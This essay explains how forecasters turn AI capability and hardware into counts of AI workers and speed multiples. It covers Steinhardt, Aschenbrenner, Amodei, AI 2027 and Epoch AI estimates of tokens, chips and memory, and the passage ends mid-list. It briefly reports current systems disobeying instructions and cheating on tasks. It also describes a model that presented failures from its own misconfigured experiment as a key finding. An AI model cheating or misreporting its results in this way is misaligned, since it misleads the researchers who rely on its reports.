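# Translating AI research progress into equivalent numbers of AI workers and thinking-speed multiples

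## Why forecasters describe AI progress as a number of workers

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often express their conclusions as a number of copies of a capable AI system, each working at some multiple of human speed. One example is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers. They estimate that once AI systems can do AI research at expert level, the computers available to a single leading developer today could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such developers now employ.

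OpenAI has enough hardware to generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) per day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on average while working for up to eight hours on AI research problems. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

The estimate of 20 million researchers describes what those machines could support if a future system matched an expert and cost about as much to run as today's systems do. Nobody is getting that much work out of the machines now. Current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or fail outright, according to the same paper.

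### Why count workers at all

Developers mostly report progress as scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. These scores are good for ranking systems but much less useful for estimating how those systems would affect a laboratory or an economy. The Remote Labor Index, for example, tests AI systems on real freelance projects. When it appeared in October 2025, the best system completed less than 2.5% of them, according to the Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, while a remote-work benchmark from OpenAI gave dramatically different results. Even if a later system completed half of the freelance projects, a forecaster couldn't calculate from that percentage how much faster a company's research would go.

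Part of the trouble is that tests favor tasks with clear instructions and clear answers. When Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham tried leading systems on their own organization's work, the systems handled well-defined tasks reliably and failed at the more open-ended parts, as Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* summarizes the result. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.)

A headcount seems to get around this, because economists already have models that calculate a growth rate from a number of workers or researchers. A forecaster who can express AI activity in the same unit can use those models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) gives the core of the argument. A shortage of labor limits economic growth, and no country can double its population every year, but companies can double their stock of AI chips. If AI could fully substitute for people, the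 workforce, and therefore the economy, could grow many times faster than it does now. Research groups apply the same reasoning to science, where comparing AI's contribution with that of human researchers also requires a common unit. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's cognitive labor is growing more than twentyfold per year, and argues that even at half the present rate of improvement, AI could overtake all human researchers in its contribution to technological progress.

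Counting in workers can mislead, though, because a human worker can do a whole job, including the parts nobody wrote down. Epoch AI counted digital workers only "on the tasks that AIs are able to perform today", and warned against reading its estimate as a number of people about to lose their jobs.

### Models, tokens and chips

A model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in 2023), is a trained AI program consisting of a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Models read and write text as tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word on average. Training is the long computation that sets the parameters, and inference is running the finished model to get work out of it. Because a model is a file, its owner can run many instances of it at once, each called a copy here.

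Researchers measure the computation used in training and inference in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that also describes its fictional company's AI workforce by number of copies and speed. Generating one token takes far less, about two FLOP for each parameter in use. Epoch AI estimates that this came to perhaps 100 to 600 billion FLOP for the later GPT-5.

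Analysts usually measure a stock of hardware in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a widely used AI chip) that would supply the same computing power. This is convenient but loses information. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using software tools) grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Counting only raw computing power would therefore have underestimated the growth in the number of agents the hardware could run.

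Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power is needed to train or run a model at a fixed level of performance. If engineers find a way to run the same model with a tenth of the FLOP, their existing data center can run ten times as many copies. Finding such savings is part of AI research and development (AI R&D), as is improving data, training methods and model designs. Most of this work happens at a computer, so AI could come to do it, which is why so many of the estimates count AI *researchers*.

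AI might improve faster if it took over that work. In the field, "takeoff" means the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, a system far beyond human cognitive ability. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists "fast takeoff" and "intelligence explosion" among the names for a rapid transition.

### Three forecasts from 2023 and 2024

The earliest of the best-known statements appears in Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (June 2023). Steinhardt extrapolated from the trends of the time to a hypothetical language model of 2030, which he expected to be "5x as fast as humans as measured by words processed per minute", with a range of 0.5 to 20 times human speed. He also expected the organization that trained it to have enough computing power for "1.8 million years of work when adjusted to human working speeds", with a range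 of 400,000 to 10 million years.

To estimate speed, he compared models with a human thinking rate of 380 words per minute. GPT-4 was already generating about 370 in April 2023, and he guessed that developers would keep increasing speed to about five times the human rate, where further gains would matter less in practice. To estimate volume, he reasoned that training a model means running it an enormous number of times in parallel, on hardware that the organization still has afterward. The computation used to train GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, could have generated 9 × 10¹¹ tokens, or about 3,400 years of thinking at the human rate. He projected the same ratio to 2030, allowing for a shortage of human-written training text, and got the 1.8 million.

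That figure is an amount of work, and a forecaster can convert it to a number of workers only by specifying how long the hardware takes to do it. Steinhardt wrote that the work would take 2.4 months, since each copy runs at five times human speed. This holds if the hardware can do a whole training run's worth of computation in 2.4 months. Elsewhere in the post, he allows for a training run of up to 1.2 years, from which he calculates that 1.5 million copies could run at human speed. Those copies would need 1.2 years to do the same work. Making each copy faster wouldn't shorten this, because the chips would still produce the same total number of tokens per day, with fewer copies running.

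He wrote that readers should take the numbers to describe a "sped-up worker" with an odd mix of skills, not a "sped-up human". His rough guess was that the model could work for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or steer it.

A year later the numbers were much bigger. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the cognitive work of a human professional. He expected the chips of about 2027 to run many millions of such systems: "perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon after at 10x+ human speed". His derivation goes through prices:

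- Tens of millions of chips, each as powerful as Nvidia's older A100, rent for about $1 an hour apiece.
- At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the whole fleet would produce around a trillion tokens an hour.
- A human thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which makes the fleet equal to some 200 million people.
- Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

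The least certain number here is the speed of human thought. Steinhardt's estimate of 380 words a minute is about 500 tokens, five times Aschenbrenner's figure, and using it in the same calculation would cut the number of workers from 100 million to 20 million. Aschenbrenner said the exact numbers mattered little beyond showing that the idea was plausible.

Later in the same chapter he tells readers to expect "100 million automated researchers each working at 100x human speed". This is a far larger claim, equivalent to ten billion people working at ordinary speed. By his reckoning, the original hardware could run about one million copies at 100 times human speed. The remaining factor of a hundred depends on the automated researchers quickly discovering how to make models run 10 or 100 times faster.

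The most famous phrase, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei defined "powerful AI" as a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that can work by itself for days or weeks. The hardware used to train it could run "millions of instances of it", each taking in information and acting at "roughly 10x-100x human speed". This forecast rests on less calculation than the other two. Amodei based the number of instances on projected sizes of computing clusters around 2027, and the speed on the observation that 2024 models could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

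Amodei kept the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) but made the image more specific. Fortune (2026) reported that he asked readers to imagine a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

The numbers of workers in these forecasts no longer look extravagant. Li and Bye calculated in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026) that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running on the most capable current models. Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the upper bound is nearly 2 billion with cheaper models. The comparison is loose because these totals cover all chip production, while Steinhardt and Amodei were each describing the hardware behind a single model. It also doesn't show whether each agent could do an expert's job.

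### What copies and speed leave out

All three forecasts combine a quantity of labor, a speed and a noun, such as "worker", "researcher" or "genius". The noun matters more than it seems to. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could surpass human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but so much faster that the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that adding members or organizing them better can improve it, and that it does best on problems that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", as Pablo and Leo put it in *Quality superintelligence*. It can do intellectual work that people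 in practice cannot do at all.

A speed multiple measures speed superintelligence, and a number of copies measures the size of a collective superintelligence. Neither measures quality, so forecasters convey it by naming a kind of worker. Amodei defines his AI workers by comparison with Nobel Prize winners. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine 100 million copies of Alec Radford, a celebrated OpenAI researcher, and then predicts that these copies will soon build systems qualitatively smarter than any human. At that point in his forecast, the quality of the systems matters most, and the number of workers no longer conveys it.

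Chan and colleagues face the same difficulty when they convert software progress into workers. If better software halves the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run exactly twice as many copies, which translates directly into twice as many workers. But there is no obvious way to convert an increase in a model's capability into a number of workers. They assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, but call this assumption "potentially questionable", since even a vast number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Headcounts are therefore most trustworthy when the number of copies changes but the ability of each copy does not.

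### From chips to consequences

Forecasters go from a data center to a claim about the world through a series of conversions, and an error in one carries into the next. They first estimate how many copies of an AI the hardware can run. Then they estimate how fast each copy runs, which an operator can increase by running fewer copies. Finally, they use trends in chips, efficiency and capability to project these values to the year in which copies are supposed to reach expert level.

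Forecasters then convert the workforce into a rate of progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues express this rate as a "progress multiplier". A company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI. The speedup is much smaller than the increase in research effort. Aschenbrenner starts with about a million times more research effort and ends with progress only ten times faster, mainly because the AI researchers would still have to share limited computing power for their experiments.

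Amodei expects further delays before faster AI research has effects outside AI, because living cells, clinical trials and human institutions move more slowly than computers. He guesses that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology at least tenfold.

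## What counts as one AI worker

An AI worker-equivalent is the amount of AI activity that produces the output of one human worker on a stated set of tasks. Forecasters often don't say which tasks they mean, and estimates of how many workers the same system equals can then differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Tasks, jobs and teams

"Equivalent to a worker" can mean at least three things. Under task equivalence, AI matches a person's output on the tasks it can already do, which is how Epoch AI counted its digital workers. Under job equivalence, it matches a person across a whole job, including working out what the tasks are. Team equivalence depends on what a group would lose without the AI. If six people with AI get as much done as ten without it, the AI is worth four people to that group.

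OpenAI's use of its own agents shows how far apart these can be. In October 2026 the agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Imagine a team of ten researchers with average usage:

- Counting only running time, the team has 57 AI workers.
- When researchers delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% of them without help. If all the team's work were like this, and agents took as long over it as people do, task equivalence would give about 26 workers.
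- Job equivalence gives zero. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, the company wrote that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.
- In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. For a team of ten, that makes the agents worth four people.

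Running time is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative, since an agent can run all day and produce nothing useful. In mid-August, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday on a similar measure, so by this count its AI workforce nearly doubled in two months.

The figure of four is closest to what a forecaster of research speed needs, although it comes from people's answers to a hypothetical question. If six people with agents can do the work of ten, each of them is about 1.7 times as productive as before. But the agents are worth four researchers only because six people remain to direct them and check their work, so a forecaster can't assume that ten times as many agents would be worth forty researchers.

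METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, derived a team-level figure differently, by measuring results at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Rundown AI reported. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but this wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for capabilities in general as roughly 1.3 to 3. To convert even an exact figure into a headcount, METR would need to know how many extra human researchers would have produced the same acceleration.

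Job equivalence is the hardest to reach, and people easily mistake success on tasks for it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Anthropic's newest model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He adds that this standard leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, polling shows that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

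### The superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives an unusually exact definition of the superhuman coder, a milestone that the scenario *AI 2027* relies on. A company has a superhuman coder if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, and if those agents would, on average, finish the coding tasks in AI research 30 times faster than the company's best engineer.

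Suppose the company has 200 research engineers. It needs to be able to run 6,000 agents, each doing the work of 30 copies of its best engineer. Together, the agents would match the coding output of 180,000 such engineers, or 900 times what the human staff would produce even if all 200 were as good as the best.

The 5% limit excludes an AI that could write any program but needed a whole data center to do it. The limit also makes the definition depend on the employer, because the same model might qualify at a company with a lot of hardware and fail at a smaller one. The required number of agents depends on the employer too. If the company hired another 200 engineers, it would need 12,000 agents, even though the AI hadn't changed.

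The speed requirement applies to the time an agent takes to finish a task. An agent must finish in one hour a job that would take the best engineer 30 hours, but it needn't write or think 30 times faster than a person. An agent that generates text at 60 times human speed could pass even if it throws half of it away, while one that thinks at 30 times human speed could fail if it then has to wait hours for a test to run.

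The AI has to match the best engineer, and Lifland and Jurkovic make this stricter by including tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise. However, the AI only has to be able to implement experiments, not come up with them or decide which to run. Researchers call skill at those choices "research taste". Lifland and Jurkovic expect that the first superhuman coder would have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company, but their definition doesn't require it. The 180,000 are therefore programmers, and a forecaster who calls them researchers is also assuming that they have research taste.

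The definition covers cost and speed as well as ability, so an AI could write code as well as any engineer for some time before it qualified. Lifland's median estimate for going from human cost and speed to 30 times better on both was about seven months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% interval of one to 48 months. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of 13.5 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic also list abilities an AI would still need to do an engineer's job after mastering RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. It would have to modify codebases of more than 500,000 lines, handle several projects that depend on one another, learn a particular company's specialized work, and work from a vague description of the goal without feedback from others, such as ready-made tests of its code. Lifland allowed six months for the last ability and three months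 or less for each of the others. The FutureSearch forecasters also allowed the most time for the last ability, 18 months. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that these figures are guesses.

### The automated coder

The same circle of forecasters later replaced this milestone with a simpler one, the automated coder. AI Futures (2025) defines it as an AI that can fully automate the coding work of a project to build AGI, "replacing the project's entire coding staff". The forecasters have also said that a company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.

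This removes the arbitrary thirties. A company can reach the milestone with many slow agents or a few fast ones, since only their total contribution matters. The choice is also one that managers could answer from experience, and it resembles the question in OpenAI's survey. There the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team for frontier agents, where an automated coder would be worth 100% of the software engineers. (The two aren't quite comparable, since the survey was about research teams.)

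The two wordings can give different answers, however. An AI can replace a whole staff only if it covers everything the staff did, but a company would choose it over the engineers if the AI alone were worth more than the engineers alone. Suppose AI could do 90% of a company's software tasks very quickly and the rest not at all. The company might well keep the AI and ask its researchers, many of whom can program, to cover the other 10%.

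The automated coder milestone also doesn't specify how many engineers the AI is equivalent to. If the company had 200 engineers, the AI would be equivalent to at least 200 on software work, but the true figure could be 210 or 20,000. Forecasters need that number to estimate how much faster research would go, and the superhuman coder milestone does specify it.

AI Futures also treats research taste separately. Its next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, matches the best human researcher in taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. An automated coder helps a project run experiments faster, while improved taste helps it choose better experiments and learn more from them.

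In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached a weaker standard, the "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Unlike the two coder milestones, this definition specifies who supervises, but it gives no success rate. A month later, OpenAI's agents were completing only 35% of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. That is consistent with the announcement, because a system that sometimes completes a three-day task with help fits the definition.

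### Many weak workers and one strong one

Even with the tasks fixed, a headcount assumes that enough weak workers can do what a strong one does. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this leads to an absurd conclusion. The standard economic model of research adds all research labor into a single total, and a weak researcher differs from a strong one only by contributing less to it. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is implausible, so is the idea that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

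How damaging this is depends on the problem. Suppose each student has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting on a certain idea. If five thousand students try independently, there is a better than 99% chance that at least one of them finds it. If a quick test can pick out the right answer, quantity replaces quality. But if the students lack the concepts the idea requires, each one's chance may be zero, in which case adding more students doesn't help. Without a quick test, someone also has to recognize the one good proposal among thousands, which takes much the same judgment as having the idea.

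Copies of one AI model have the same parameters, so they're likely to share blind spots, perhaps more than the students do. A thousand attempts by these copies may therefore amount to far fewer independent ones.

The usual defense of headcounts is that they work as an approximation among workers of similar ability. If two engineers can both do every task in a job, and one takes ten hours where the other takes eight, it's reasonable to count the slower one as 0.8 of the faster. The approximation fails when one of them can't do some of the tasks at any speed.

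In Tadepalli's model, human and AI labor add together only if the share of research tasks AI can do is at least as large as its share of the combined workforce. With *L* human researchers and AI labor worth *X* researchers on the tasks it can do, that share is *X* / (*L* + *X*). For example, 100 people and AI worth 900 researchers make a team worth 1,000 only if AI can do at least 90% of the tasks. Below that, too much of the work is left to the people, and they slow the team down.

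This condition gets harder to meet as the forecasts get bigger. For a million AI researchers to count in full alongside a thousand people, AI would have to be able to do about 99.9% of the tasks. Chan and colleagues' estimate implies roughly that ratio of AI researchers to people. Their estimate describes a future expert-level system, so it doesn't contradict the condition, but "expert" would have to mean able to do nearly all of the tasks.

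### How close present systems come

Three sets of results from late 2026 give a sense of the distance. They use different tasks and standards of success, and they don't agree.

OpenAI's figures come from real work that its researchers gave to agents. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded on tasks whose outcomes it could determine, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one human intervention.

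Better agents may not explain all of the improvement. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may have learned what to delegate. This could matter a lot, because success rates vary so much by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A team that delegated equal amounts of each would average 52%. If it shifted to three-quarters monitoring, its average would rise above 65% with the same agents.

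In interviews, OpenAI researchers also criticized the agents' research judgment, which a success rate doesn't measure. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) takes the figures as evidence against forecasts based on benchmarks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based estimates of the task length AI can handle were 33 times what OpenAI saw in its own work.

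The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing a unit of paid work. It consists of 240 end-to-end freelance projects, according to Tech Brew (2025). Human evaluators compare the AI's result with a professional's and count it as a success only if a client would accept it as commissioned work. An example from HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* shows how strict this standard is. An AI might produce an attractive window design, but nobody will pay for it if the dimensions are wrong.

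HCAMag reported that the leading system in mid-2026 succeeded on 4.17% of projects, slightly above the 2.5% of October 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a 41.3% success rate for that model at a high-effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A headcount based on this index would have risen about tenfold within months.

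Still, completing 41.3% of projects acceptably doesn't make the AI equivalent to 41.3% of a freelancer. A client who used it for everything would get unacceptable work more than half the time, and would need someone competent to identify that work. The projects also come already defined, with a brief and an agreed deliverable.

In the October round of Epoch AI's test on its own work, researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they graded the results against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

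Hong and colleagues warn against reading that as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. They would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the output length limit set too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. A reader who trusted the write-up would have believed a false result, which may be worse than having no result.

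In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the employee standard. This is less damning than it sounds, because Hong and colleagues had already removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on most first tries. Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers remove tasks once models can do them, models will always fail most of the remaining tasks, and the result is weak evidence of how much of Epoch's work AI could take over in total.

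That may explain some of the gap between Epoch's results and the Remote Labor Index. Another likely reason is that Epoch's tasks included the open-ended work that models handle worst, such as picking up a house style from examples and planning research.

### What a count has to state

A number of AI workers means little unless the forecaster says which tasks it covers. OpenAI's agents would make a decent workforce for monitoring training runs but a poor one for writing serving code. A single count for "AI research" therefore depends on an unstated assumption about how much of the research consists of each task.

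The forecaster also has to say which human counts as one worker. The definition of a superhuman coder uses a company's best engineer, while Epoch used an ordinary employee. If the best engineer produced as much as three average ones, the 180,000 in the earlier example would become 540,000 when counted in average engineers, on the same chips.

The number of AI workers also depends on how good work must be to count as done. Epoch's leading models would each count as 0.65 of a worker on those tasks if credited with their average score, but as zero if credited only with work that Epoch would accept. The stricter standard is usually safer for research, because later work builds on earlier results and an unnoticed error spreads.

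Time spent supervising agents can make their net contribution negative. Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks and agents complete 46% of them, saving 13.8 hours of human work. If checking each result takes half an hour, the researcher spends five hours on checks and saves 8.8 hours overall, a little over one workday. If each check takes an hour and a half, checking takes 15 hours and the researcher would have done better to delegate nothing, unless the failed attempts produced something useful.

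## How many copies the available hardware can run

Most estimates of the size of an AI workforce come from a single division:

copies = inference compute available ÷ compute needed per worker

The compute available and the compute one AI worker needs have to cover the same period. If a data center can perform 10²⁵ FLOP a day and one worker needs 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, it can support ten million workers.

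Outsiders can estimate the inference compute fairly well from chip sales figures and from the data center power draw that companies sometimes disclose. The compute needed per worker is much harder to estimate, because nobody has built an AI that can do everything a worker does. Forecasters have tried to estimate it from the human brain, the computation used in training, the number of tokens a task takes, and the memory on the chips.

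### The brain as a yardstick

The oldest approach assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain performs. Joe Carlsmith estimated that amount in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. One of his methods counts the signals passing between neurons. A brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the three ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Overall, he thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, given the right software, which he thought might be very hard to create.

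Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, from the same organization and the same year, used estimates of the brain's computing power to guess how large a transformative AI model would have to be and how much computation its training would take. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff builds on hers. In one illustration, Davidson supposes that AGI runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, ten times Carlsmith's figure, in a year when 10³⁷ FLOP are available and a tenth of them, 10³⁶, go to AI systems doing software research. One copy running all year uses about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so 10³⁶ FLOP could support around 3 trillion copies.

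That number is so large because Davidson also assumes that AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train, 50 billion times as much as GPT-4. If AGI takes that much compute, the world will have an enormous amount of hardware by the time it arrives. With 2025 hardware, the same approach gives a workforce the size of a small city.

Using one compute figure for every kind of work is also a simplification. In GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth, the compute needed to run an AI worker can vary substantially with the task. Suppose half the hours in a job go to tasks needing 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and half to tasks needing 10¹⁶. The average requirement is about 5 × 10¹⁵, almost all of it from the more demanding tasks. A forecaster who used 10¹⁵ as a middle value would overestimate the workforce about fivefold.

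### Reusing the training hardware

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that whoever creates the first human-level AI must have had enough computing power to train it. He estimated that the same computing power could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

Inputs in line with the biological anchors work reproduce his figure. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and each copy runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

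- A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy uses 3.15 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year.
- 10³⁰ ÷ (3.15 × 10²¹) is about 317 million copies.

Like Steinhardt's 1.8 million years, this figure is an amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took 100 days, the same machines could do 3.65 times the training computation in a year, enough to run about 1.2 billion copies at once.

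Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, while generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The compute from a training run can therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute could generate about 900 billion, the figure Steinhardt started from.

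The shortcut gives the amount of training data such a model would need to match Karnofsky's figure. Someone thinking at 380 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 270 million tokens in a year. For 317 million copies to think at that rate for a year, the model would need to have been trained on about 28 quadrillion tokens. Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion, nearly 2,000 times fewer, and the compute used in that training would run only about 170,000 copies for a year.

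This shows that the hardware used to train a model won't necessarily support a workforce of hundreds of millions. I don't think it refutes Karnofsky, since he wasn't assuming a language model trained on human text. The shortcut also leaves out the training compute that developers now use to let models attempt problems and learn from the results, which is substantial.

Davidson applied the same reasoning to GPT-4. He assumed training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which means OpenAI's hardware was performing about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At 10¹² FLOP per token, that hardware could generate 3 million tokens a second. If each copy produces ten tokens a second, it could run 300,000 copies.

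A company may have more or less hardware for running an AI than it used to train it. If it keeps training new models, it can use only some of its chips to run copies. But if its AI could do any remote job, the company would earn so much from each chip that it could outbid most other customers for rented ones. It could then run many more copies than its training hardware supports, unless security concerns kept the AI on its own machines.

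### Counting tokens

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's GPT-5 was equivalent to on tasks it could already do. Epoch AI divided its estimate of the model's daily token output by the number of tokens in one person's working day, a method that doesn't rely on a comparison with the brain.

To estimate daily output, Epoch AI started with hardware. It estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so 480,000 of them could in theory perform 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Chips generating text are idle much of the time while data loads, so Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI got between 5% and 30% of the theoretical maximum. The result was roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens.

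Epoch AI then checked this against usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, based on its growth up to June 2025. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for customers who use GPT-5 through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion.

Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so the figure for OpenAI is at least plausible. (The comparison is loose, because "processed" usually includes text that a model reads as well as text it writes.)

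The second half of the calculation is less reliable. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens of thought in eight hours, so OpenAI's daily output equals that of about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth the same as a token of human thought, and there's no particular reason why it should be. GPT-5 can translate a document using far fewer tokens than a human translator would, but it may need many more than a person would to find a bug.

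Epoch AI therefore made a second calculation from METR's software tasks, which come with measurements of how long skilled people take. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people.

Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. Epoch AI put the combined staff of the leading AI developers at about 10,000.

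Chan and colleagues used the same method to arrive at their estimate of 20 million researchers. Their figure of 500,000 tokens per working day came from RE-Bench. Their range of 2 million to 200 million researchers, unlike Epoch AI's range, isn't a statistical interval.

Both of the estimate's main inputs may be too low. The figure of 10 trillion tokens a day is a round number, about half of Epoch AI's estimate from a year earlier, and OpenAI's hardware has grown since then. Epoch AI later used the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed to estimate its stock at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. More hardware would raise the number of researchers. But 500,000 tokens may not be enough for a researcher's full day of work. In the original RE-Bench results, human experts with eight hours narrowly outscored the best agents, even though the tasks were scored automatically and so suited AI better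 than most research does. Requiring more tokens for each day of work would bring the number of researchers back down.

### Counting by memory

Estimates that start from FLOP can go wrong when memory, rather than arithmetic, slows the chips down. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that the hardware has to read the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory for every token it generates. The KV cache holds the context the model is working with and grows with each token. The hardware can read the parameters once and use them for many agents at the same time, but each agent needs its own cache.

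Suppose a server has 2,000 gigabytes of memory and can read 50,000 gigabytes a second. The model's parameters occupy 800 gigabytes, and each agent's cache takes up 12. The remaining 1,200 gigabytes have room for 100 agents. To produce the next token for all of them, the server reads its entire memory, which takes 0.04 seconds, so each agent gets 25 tokens a second. If the agents' tasks get longer and each cache doubles in size, the server has room for only 50 agents. Each still gets 25 tokens a second, so the server's total output halves. A forecaster who counted only the FLOP on the server's specification sheet would miss the drop.

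AI workers are meant for long tasks. Coding agents can run for hundreds of turns, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, and their context can become very large.

Jason Li of Epoch AI made memory the starting point of his October 2026 report, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and its supply limits how many of them manufacturers can produce. The estimate has three steps:

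- Project the shipments of HBM from 2025 through 2027.
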